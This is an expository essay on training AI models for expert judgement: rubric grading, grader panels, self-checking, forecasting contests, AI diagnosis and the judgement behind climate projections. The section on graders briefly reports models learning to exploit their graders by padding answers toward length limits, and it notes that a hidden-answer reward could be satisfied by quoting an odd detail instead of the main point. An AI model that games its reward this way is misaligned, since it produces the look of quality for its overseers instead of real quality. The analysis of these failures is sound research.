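A reference works well when good answers resemble each other. For the storm drain, it could help a grader notice that Answer C gives the wrong kind of rainfall. But it could also lead the grader to mark down a sound answer that uses a different method and reaches a different range. Greater agreement among graders would not rule out this mistake, because they would all be reading the same reference.

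### Panels of graders

Using several graders could reduce the influence of any one grader's habits. To measure how much the choice of grader matters, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, first trained Qwen3-4B-Base five times on medical questions, using the same rubrics but a different grader each time. The five resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about half the gain from training with the best grader.

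The graders also tended to reward longer answers. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, 4 per cent of the untrained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training with one grader, 97 per cent did. With another grader, a penalty for length cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and slightly raised its score.

Averaging two graders' marks worked less well than using the better grader alone. Models trained with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or only DeepSeek-V3.1 as the grader scored 0.296 and 0.338 respectively, while a model trained on the average of their marks scored 0.307. Liu and colleagues then excluded any answer on which the two marks differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale, by giving it its group's mean score so that it had no effect on the update. This excluded about 5 per cent of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

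The best version also gave more weight to graders whose marks were less uncertain. A language model assigns a probability to every possible mark, so the researchers could calculate the expected mark and its variance. They set each grader's weight to 1/(1 + variance). For example, if one grader puts all its probability on 3 out of 5 and another splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5, the second grader's expected mark is 4, its variance is 1 and its weight is one half. The combined mark is 3.33, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. With this weighting, and with disputed answers left out, training with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.364.

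The improvement depended heavily on how much disagreement the researchers allowed. In a test on 1,000 conversations, ignoring answers with disagreement above the 30 per cent threshold raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but thresholds of 25 and 35 per cent both gave lower scores than keeping every answer. On multiple-choice science questions, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, but the difference is not statistically significant.

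Leaving out disputed answers also has a drawback that a benchmark may not show. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter could remove an answer on which one grader had correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. The filter also cannot catch a mistake that both graders make, such as giving credit for Answer C's range.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues randomly left out criteria to make a rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead introduced the criteria one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. The grader compared the stories in each group two at a time, and a story's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Every 100 steps, they added a criterion, such as character development, and gave it half the weight.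 The older criteria shared the rest.

The 100-step interval came from an experiment in which each model was trained on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point gave the model something new to improve before its stories got worse in other ways.

When the model was trained with a fixed rubric, its stories beat the original model's stories 57.5 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-5.2. Randomly leaving out criteria raised this to 65.7 per cent, and the curriculum raised it to 73.9 per cent. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred the curriculum model's stories 70.5 per cent of the time. Because the annotators had no part in the training, this is unusually good evidence for a method of this kind.

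On medical conversations, the method improved HealthBench scores by 14.6 per cent over the original model, compared with 8.3 per cent for a fixed rubric and 13.5 per cent for rubrics written separately for each question. The curriculum's main advantage over the separate rubrics was that it needed only 13 general criteria.

### Models that check their own work

In the story experiment, a model improved by learning from its own judgements. Motwani and colleagues explain this by a gap between how well a model writes and how well it judges. They calculate the gap by taking the average quality of the answer the model picks as the best of *N* attempts and subtracting the average quality of a single answer. A positive gap means the model can recognise answers that are better than those it usually writes. In their tests, the gap appeared with only two attempts, grew as *N* increased, and was larger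 for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, so the gap shows that the small models' choices agreed with a stronger grader's.

Developers can also train models to judge answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and then judge whether their own solutions were right. They rewarded some models only for correct solutions and others only for correct judgements. The largest model solved problems about equally well either way, averaging 38.9 per cent accuracy after training on solving and 38.4 per cent after training on judging. It used only about a quarter as many tokens per problem after training on judging as it did after training on solving.

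Practice at solving helped judging much less. The smallest model correctly judged 45.6 per cent of another model's solutions at first, 46.0 per cent after practice at solving and 62.3 per cent after practice at judging. For the middle-sized model, practice at solving reduced the figure from 59.8 to 55.2 per cent. A model that gets better at writing answers may therefore not get better at grading them. Practice at judging also depended on a checker, a program that compared each solution with an answer key to establish whether the model had judged it correctly.

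Two other methods remove the grader altogether. One of them, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), relies on the fact that a model usually writes better answers when it can see the rubric. One copy of the model answers without the rubric, while another copy, with the rubric in its prompt, supplies a probability for each possible next token. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. This avoids a grader's mistakes but keeps any mistakes in the rubric.

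*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) proposes turning an open-ended task into one with a hidden answer. A program chooses and records the answer, so it can check any guess exactly. For instance, one model could summarise one of five similar articles, and another could guess which article it was. The reward needs no grader, but it measures only whether the summary identifies the article, which a summary could do by quoting an odd detail and leaving out the main point.

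### Accepted practice and disputed questions

The main objection to all these methods is that a rubric contains only what its authors already know how to recognise. A model can learn accepted practice from a rubric, but a rubric cannot be used to resolve a disagreement among the experts who would have to write it.

Suppose that hydrologists agree that advice about the storm drain should include a range but disagree about how to calculate it. Some extrapolate from the local rainfall record, while others use simulations because the record contains no storms from a climate as warm as that of 2060. Training teaches the model to prefer simulations if the rubric rewards their use, or to discuss both methods if the rubric rewards that. Neither rubric provides evidence about which method is more accurate. A reference answer has the same limitation because somebody had to choose it, and a panel that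 ignores disputed answers would tend to ignore the ones that matter most here. Bansal and colleagues also warn that a small group's blind spots can spread through a rubric into every answer the trained model gives.

There is good reason to think that rubrics can take a model beyond imitating its teachers, because judging can be easier than producing. A hydrologist may recognise advice that meets 20 criteria at once even if she can't write it herself. A model trained on her rubric could therefore write better advice than she does, much as the story-writing model learned to write stories that it could previously only pick out.

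The reply fails when a grader cannot judge an answer's quality from the answer alone. Two projections could be equally clear, cite the same evidence and admit the same uncertainties, while only one makes the right assumption about clouds. To recognise the better one, a grader would need the knowledge that the experts lack. The advantage can also disappear during training, as it did when overall story quality began to fall after 100 steps of training on one criterion. Finally, an answer earns no credit under a fixed rubric for a point the rubric's writers did not anticipate, even though the same point might change an expert's mind.

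### What the tests compared

None of these studies tested a trained model against events that happened later. They used answer keys, people's preferences or other graders.

| Study | Method | How the researchers tested the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Rubrics | A grader with doctors' rubrics; an answer key |
| Yu and colleagues | Rubrics with some automatic checks | Answer keys; a grader for open-ended questions |
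| Bansal and colleagues | Rubric based on expert opinion | Known answers; two graders not used in training |
| Shi and colleagues | Reference answers | Graders |
| Liu and colleagues | Panels | A grader with doctors' rubrics; an answer key |
| Motwani and colleagues | Rubric curriculum | Graders; three professional annotators |
| Chen and colleagues | Self-checking | Answer keys |

A high HealthBench score means that a grader judged the answers to meet criteria written by doctors, but it does not show that patients who followed the advice recovered sooner. The criteria rest partly on clinical trials, so they carry some information about real outcomes, but grading against them could not reveal a mistake that the doctors shared.

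Developers could run a stricter test on questions with shorter delays. They could train one copy of a model with a flood-risk rubric, ask it and a copy without that training which of a city's drains will overflow in the next two winters, and compare both sets of answers with the city's records. Once the outcomes are known, developers can also use them as training scores, without a grader.

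## Forecasting and diagnosis, where the answer arrives later

Forecasters and doctors have to use judgement, but they often find out later whether they were right. An election produces a winner, and a biopsy may confirm what was making a patient ill. The answer comes too late to help with the original decision, but people can use it to measure how good the judgement was and to train models.

### Scoring a forecast

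The most common measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of

(*o*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave for event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, estimate the chance that each of five storm drains will overflow this winter.

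| Drain | Ana | Ben | Overflowed? | Ana's penalty | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | No | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.108** | **0.170** |

Ben's forecasts were closer on four of the five drains, but he was penalized more for his one confident mistake than Ana was for all her caution. If the fifth drain had also overflowed, Ana would have scored 0.148 and Ben 0.010, so a single storm could have reversed their ranking.

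Forecasters get the best Brier score, on average, by saying what they really believe. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average penalty is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid the second, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance but only about 0.01 for an event with a 1 per cent chance. A low score may therefore just mean that the questions were easy, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

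Even then, it takes many questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities, all close to 50 per cent, and a rival is always 10 percentage points too high or too low. The better forecaster gains 0.01 per question on average, but chance moves the difference on each question by about 0.1. It takes 400 questions for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, and the better forecaster still has only about an even chance of a statistically significant lead. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated the same problem and found that even 100 questions were often too few to separate a perfect forecaster from a noisy one.

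In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) notes that the winner of a large tournament need not be among the most accurate contestants, even under a good scoring system, which favours the more accurate of any two. With hundreds of entrants, some who make bold forecasts will be lucky.

### AI in forecasting contests

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and its Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the previous Cup, which had about 50 questions, people came first and second and an AI third. With so few questions, luck could easily have affected the exact order, but several systems were doing well at once. AI held five of the top ten places on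 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had argued that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since started working with a company that makes forecasting systems.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. For each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every round. The last column of the table converts that average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the right answer than the humans did.

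| Round | Bots' average score | Probability shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer questions ran from May to August. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time. The standard error is therefore about 3 points, so the result is compatible with either team being about 6 points better. A lead as large as the professionals' a year earlier is very unlikely.

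Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The questions are closer to everyday forecasting than to climate projection. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Wilson gives examples from the spring round, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months and where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. To answer the second, a forecaster needs recent temperatures and some knowledge of how they vary from month to month, but gets little help from knowing how much the planet will warm by 2060.

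A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, concluded in July that the best systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions could be answered from sports databases or climate records, and that a model could do well by copying prediction markets. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters, none had clearly beaten it, although the best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

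The objection applies less to the Metaculus comparison, where Wilson's team hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. But it matters for questions about 2060. No market has a record of pricing such questions well, so a model would have nothing reliable to copy.

### Training on questions with known outcomes

Developers can get many more scores from past events than by waiting for new ones. They collect questions whose outcomes are known, ask the model for a probability as if the outcome were still in the future, and use the negative Brier score as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a model of 14 billion parameters. If the model failed to state a probability, one version of the reward was −1, the worst possible score, and another was −0.25, the same as for saying 50 per cent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*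 (Xu et al., 2026) reports that one model of this size was as accurate as larger leading models and better calibrated.

Early experiments produced modest gains. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts them at 5 to 10 per cent of the Brier score, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. It also warns that models trained for long enough may give probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, a sign that their forecasts no longer reflect the evidence properly.

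The training formula could contribute to this. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance and the model makes two forecasts, 70 and 90 per cent. The 70 per cent forecast is better on average, with a Brier penalty of 0.21 against 0.25. But because GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, the better of two answers always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90 per cent forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4. Over many similar questions, training would push the model towards overconfidence. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes an experiment on how the division affects a forecasting agent.

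Leaked answers are a more familiar problem. A model may have read about the outcome during pretraining, or its search tool may return an article written after the event. *AlphaBet*'s proof that its reward favours honest forecasts assumes that no information about outcomes leaks. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events so that an agent can research each one from a fixed collection of documents and update its forecast on successive dates. Its tests use 230 events held out of training, and the agent sees neither outcomes nor market prices.

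Live questions are safer because nobody knows the answers yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent to forecast open questions and rewarded it once the outcomes were known. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each of eight days of training and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. The predictions improved over the eight days. But this schedule works only for events that are settled quickly.

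Even without leaks, one outcome can teach the wrong lesson. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model for matching what happened can encourage reasoning that rationalises the outcome. If a long-shot candidate wins an election, training reinforces the arguments that favoured the candidate, including bad ones. This should average out over many elections, but not if the questions share a cause. A war could move oil prices, shipping costs and inflation together, so 100 questions about them would contain much less information than 100 unrelated ones. If the errors on every pair of *n* questions have correlation *ρ*, the questions are worth about

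*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. Thousands of questions about the climate of one decade would have the same problem.

### Diagnosis

Doctors also weigh incomplete evidence, and tests or the course of the illness often show later whether they were right. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the system's results with those of generalist doctors who worked through the same kind of simulation.

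| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

With 304 hard cases, chance could shift the system's score by only about 4 percentage points either way. Access to reference material made a bigger difference to the doctors' score. The doctors who got 36 per cent right could use textbooks and search the internet. Without these, doctors got 22 per cent right, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described an earlier version of the study, which reported up to 85 per cent for the system and about 20 per cent for doctors without reference works. The doctors in both versions were generalists. Hospitals would usually send cases this hard to specialists or a team, and the study tested neither.

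Diagnosis is also more orderly in the simulation than in practice. Every case has an established diagnosis, whereas many real patients get better or go elsewhere before anyone finds out what was wrong. A journal selects cases for their interest, so a system that favours rare diseases will do better on them than in a clinic where most patients with a cough have a cold. This is less of a problem with the emergency cases, which came from hospital records. But, as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

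According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. So progress in general-purpose models has already improved AI's performance at one kind of expert judgement, though the study cannot separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Medicine also has an enormous written record of cases with confirmed diagnoses, whereas there is much less evidence of how a planet responds to a rapid rise in carbon dioxide.

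### From months to decades

If AI can match the best forecasters over a few months, people might reasonably have more trust in its forecasts for 2060. One reason is that good forecasters use many of the same methods however far ahead they are predicting. They start from how often similar events have happened, look for reasons why this case might differ, and avoid claiming more certainty than they have. Accuracy also does not necessarily collapse over longer periods.

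The best direct evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The paper scores these forecasts by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfectly separating the two kinds of event gives 1.

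*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that on nuclear weapons, the specialists still scored 0.97 at 25 years and the generalists 0.89, and that the specialists' advantage grew with the horizon. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and scores were lower, at 0.86 even for five-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Two topics are too few to establish a general pattern, but if there is one, an AI system that clearly beats non-experts on one-year questions in some field deserves more trust about later decades.

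These results may also make forecasting look more reliable than it is. The researchers chose things that change slowly. Most countries without nuclear weapons in 1988, for example, still had none 25 years later. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the high scores reflect some mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. AUC also depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who gave 2 per cent to everything that did not happen and 4 per cent to everything that did would score a perfect 1, even though 4 per cent is far too low for events that happened. An engineer sizing a drain needs to know how much rain to expect, which a correct ranking of cities by flood risk would not provide.

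Short-range tests can also miss errors that matter later. Suppose a system underestimates global warming by 0.01°C a year. Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1°C from one year to the next, so if the system made a new one-year forecast each year, the average error would take about 400 years to reach twice its standard error. Yet a forecast for 2060 made in 2026 would be about a third of a degree too low. Two systems could therefore score equally well on annual forecasts and still disagree substantially about 2060.

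Direct tests of long-range forecasts are scarce because they take so long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the ideal study as a set of experiments with many methods and questions, but each experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Discussion among forecasters is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

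Developers could get some results sooner by pretraining a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and asking it to predict the following 25 years. The model could not have memorized the outcomes. However, it would have far less text to learn from than a modern model, so a poor result would be weak evidence about what a modern model could do.

Forecasting skill may also fail when the world changes in ways the past does not suggest. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander describes similar misses every year. A much warmer climate might be a similar break with experience, although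 physics constrains the climate and nothing comparable constrains the pace of invention.

Forecasting contests mostly ask whether something will happen, while climate projections are conditional on emissions. Alexander also reports that, about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

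Conditional questions are also hard to score, since only one of the conditions comes true. The institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare an AI system's conditional forecasts with the outcomes of all these games.

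## Where judgement enters a climate projection

Climate scientists usually describe a climate by its averages over about thirty years, because shorter averages depend too much on chance. Global temperature records begin in about 1850, so they contain only five complete thirty-year periods, the last of which ended in 1999. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day can check more than five forecasts in a week.

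The future will also differ from the record. Weather forecasters have about 45 years of good forecasts and outcomes, or some 16,000 days, and a new day rarely falls outside that range of conditions, according to RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists. The climate record is much shorter and covers only a small range of forcing, the outside influence on the planet's energy balance. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) estimate that human activity added about 2.7 watts per square metre of forcing between 1750 and 2019. Their chapter, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, is part of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Doubling the pre-industrial amount of carbon dioxide would by itself add about 3.9 watts per square metre, and no thermometer record covers a planet with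 that much carbon dioxide.

### From emissions to a stated range

A projection of a city's rainfall in 2060 depends on eight steps. People can test part of each step now, but every step also requires some judgement.

| Step | What people can test now | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenario | Whether emissions have followed it so far | Which futures are worth studying |
| Physical equations | Agreement with measurements | Which processes to include |
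| Numerical method | Whether errors shrink as the grid gets finer | How fine a grid is worth the computing time |
| Parameterization of clouds | Agreement with clouds as they are today | Whether the formula will hold in a warmer climate |
| Tuning | The match with the recent climate | Which mismatches to tolerate |
| Set of models | Each model's match with past climates | How independent the models are |
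| Weighting | How each weighting would have done in the past | How much past success counts for the future |
| Stated range | Whether the arithmetic is right | How much to allow for unknown errors |

Modellers choose several possible paths for emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth, and calculate the climate for each. They do not try to predict which path emissions will take, so a projection can be sound even if emissions follow a different one.

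The equations and the numerical method leave the least room for disagreement. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and solves the Navier–Stokes equations on it, together with equations for heat and moisture. As Schneider notes, mathematicians have well-established theories of when such numerical solutions are stable and approach the true solution.

Many clouds are smaller than the model's grid spacing, so the model needs a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates their effect from average conditions such as temperature and humidity. Researchers can compare these formulas with satellite images, laboratory experiments and aircraft measurements. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) describes Chris Bretherton's 2008 flight off northern Chile, in a plane full of instruments, to collect data on clouds. Such data show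 how clouds behave now, but the formula also has to work on a warmer planet.

The choice of formula can greatly affect projected warming. In one experiment that Forster and colleagues describe, replacing the atmosphere in a climate model with another version changed the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 1.4°C, while replacing the ocean changed it by less than 0.05°C. Decades of finer grids and better formulas have not brought different models' estimates of this warming closer together. The estimates differed more in the generation of models available for the 2021 report than in the one before it.

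Parameterizations contain numbers that measurements do not determine precisely, so modellers adjust them until the simulated climate resembles the real one. This tuning makes a good match with the past weaker evidence of a model's accuracy, because the modellers may have used past warming to achieve it. Models that match the past well can also still project different amounts of future warming. In a 2012 study, researchers ran several thousand versions of one model with different settings and kept those that had a realistic climate and reproduced the observed warming. Under a single emissions scenario, the remaining versions projected that 2050 would be 1.4 to 3°C warmer than the average for 1961 to 1990.

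Models that reproduce past warming equally well can project different future warming because two errors can cancel out. Aerosols, tiny particles from sources such as burning coal, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. By 2019, greenhouse gases had added about 3.84 watts per square metre, and aerosols had offset between 0.4 and 1.7 of that. The table shows three made-up models in which warming is the net forcing multiplied by a fixed response. All three reproduce the 1.29°C of warming that people had caused by 2019. The last column gives the warming if greenhouse forcing rose to 5 watts per square metre and the aerosols disappeared.

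| Aerosol cooling (watts per square metre) | Warming per watt per square metre | Warming by 2019 | Later warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.375°C | 1.29°C | 1.9°C |
| 1.1 | 0.471°C | 1.29°C | 2.4°C |
| 1.7 | 0.603°C | 1.29°C | 3.0°C |

A test against total past warming could not distinguish between these models. Warming since the 1970s is a better test because errors in aerosol cooling had less effect on it.

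Research centres run their models on the same scenarios to make the results comparable. But the centres share code, and some borrow entire components, so ten models that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Teams may also retune or abandon a model with odd results before publication. For these reasons, Forster and colleagues do not treat the spread of the models' results as a reliable sample of what could happen.

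### Combining the evidence on climate sensitivity

If the models are not a reliable sample, somebody has to decide how much to rely on them and how wide a range to state. The IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity shows how its authors made those decisions. Climate sensitivity is the amount the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Nobody can measure it directly, because the deep ocean takes many centuries to finish warming. In its simplest form it is

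*S* = *F* / *λ*

Here *F* is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and *λ* is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Forster and colleagues put *F* at 3.93 and *λ* at 1.16, which makes *S* about 3.4°C. Their range for *λ* is symmetrical, from 0.51 to 1.81, but the low end gives an *S* of 7.7°C, which is much further from 3.4°C than the value of about 2°C at the high end. This is why researchers find it harder to rule out a very high sensitivity than a very low one. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in *λ*.

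Forster and colleagues used four kinds of evidence:

- Process understanding: estimates of how clouds, water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate respond to warming, which together determine *λ*.
- The instrumental record: measured warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the forcing and the heat that the ocean has absorbed.
- Past climates: ice ages and warm periods that scientists reconstruct from indirect evidence.
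- Emergent constraints: relationships, across many models, between sensitivity and something people can measure. For example, if the models that cool more after a volcanic eruption also have a higher sensitivity, the cooling after Pinatubo erupted in 1991 helps to show which models are closer to the truth.

In the table, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent.

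| Evidence | Central estimate | Range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | Very likely 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Instrumental record | 2.5 to 3.5°C | Very likely above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3 to 3.4°C | Very likely above 1.5°C, extremely likely below 8°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3°C | Very likely 1.5 to 5°C |
| **Combined** | **3°C** | **Very likely 2 to 5°C** |

The combined range is narrower than any complete range above it because separate kinds of evidence reinforce each other. If someone starts with even odds that sensitivity is below 2°C, and each of two kinds of evidence would alone lower the probability to 10 per cent, their combined effect depends on whether they are independent. If they are, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9 and then to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If both rest on the same measurements, the probability stays at 10 per cent.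 The IPCC's evidence lies between these extremes, because climate models contribute to all four kinds and some emergent constraints use the same warming record as the instrumental estimates.

Forster and colleagues noted that a formal statistical calculation was possible but complex. Instead, they weighed the evidence using the same principles and rounded to the nearest half degree. Several kinds of evidence supported 2°C as the lower limit. Emergent constraints suggested 5°C as the upper limit. Because that method is fairly new, they also considered a statistical combination of the other evidence, which gave a similar number. They had less evidence for the narrower "likely" range, and set its limits at 2.5 and 4°C, about halfway between 3°C and the outer limits.

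The halfway rule is sensible, but it does not follow from the evidence, and another group of experts might have used a different one. The authors also chose not to widen the final range for unknown errors, because they had already allowed for such errors in the separate estimates and thought it improbable that all four kinds of evidence were wrong in the same direction. Both decisions are judgements, because no agreed procedure produces them. The authors explained both, so they are easy to find and criticise.

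The new range was a substantial change. A 1979 report named after the meteorologist Jule Charney had put sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that as its likely range in 2013.

### Models that warm too fast

Some models fall outside even the IPCC's wider range. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, says in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* that about 20 per cent of the latest generation of models project warming of 5°C or more when carbon dioxide doubles. A few others project less than 2°C.

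Some of the hot models became more sensitive because modellers had used laboratory experiments, field measurements and satellites to correct errors in clouds that contain both ice and liquid water. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but acknowledge that individual improvements can change their sensitivity in the meantime. Although the corrected clouds looked more like real ones, the hot models generally warmed more than the planet did after the 1970s. The few that researchers used to simulate the distant past also gave temperatures outside the range that the geological evidence supports.

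The IPCC had traditionally treated every model equally, a practice scientists call "model democracy", but ended this in its 2021 report, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* Forster and colleagues thought it wrong to reject a model for its sensitivity alone, without testing it against observations. They left the models' own sensitivities out of the assessed range because the four kinds of evidence already drew on the models. The IPCC then projected global temperature with much simpler models, constrained to fit the assessed ranges. The hot models remained useful as examples of unlikely but dangerous futures.

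This solution does little for an engineer sizing a storm drain. The simple models calculate global temperature, but the engineer needs the heaviest hour of rain in one city, which comes from the full models, including the hot ones. Hausfather and his co-authors wrote in Carbon Brief's *Guest post* that the IPCC's approach had created a problem for studies of local extremes and rainfall. They proposed simple ways to give the hot models less weight, but each research team has to decide whether to use them.

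### What "very likely" means

The IPCC uses two scales to express uncertainty. One gives probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. Ranges in square brackets in its *Summary for Policymakers* are normally very likely ranges. The other scale is confidence, which depends on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Confidence can differ between the two ends of a range. Forster and colleagues have high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C for climate sensitivity but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C, because they could not rule out higher values.

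The IPCC calls these terms "calibrated language", meaning that each has an agreed definition. Testing whether they are calibrated in the forecaster's sense would require collecting many statements that the IPCC called very likely and checking whether at least nine in ten came true. Many of those statements concern the end of this century, and the planet has only one climate sensitivity, which nobody will observe directly for centuries.

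The IPCC will probably not revise its range before 2028. All four schedules that governments were considering in October put the physical science report of its seventh assessment in April or May 2028, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The IPCC chose the authors in August 2025, and drafting is well under way. But governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the assessment's three parts, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports. They disagree about whether all three should be ready for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028. On 4 December the IPCC announced that governments had put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

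### How past projections turned out

Scientists have been projecting global warming for long enough to check their early projections against observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little.

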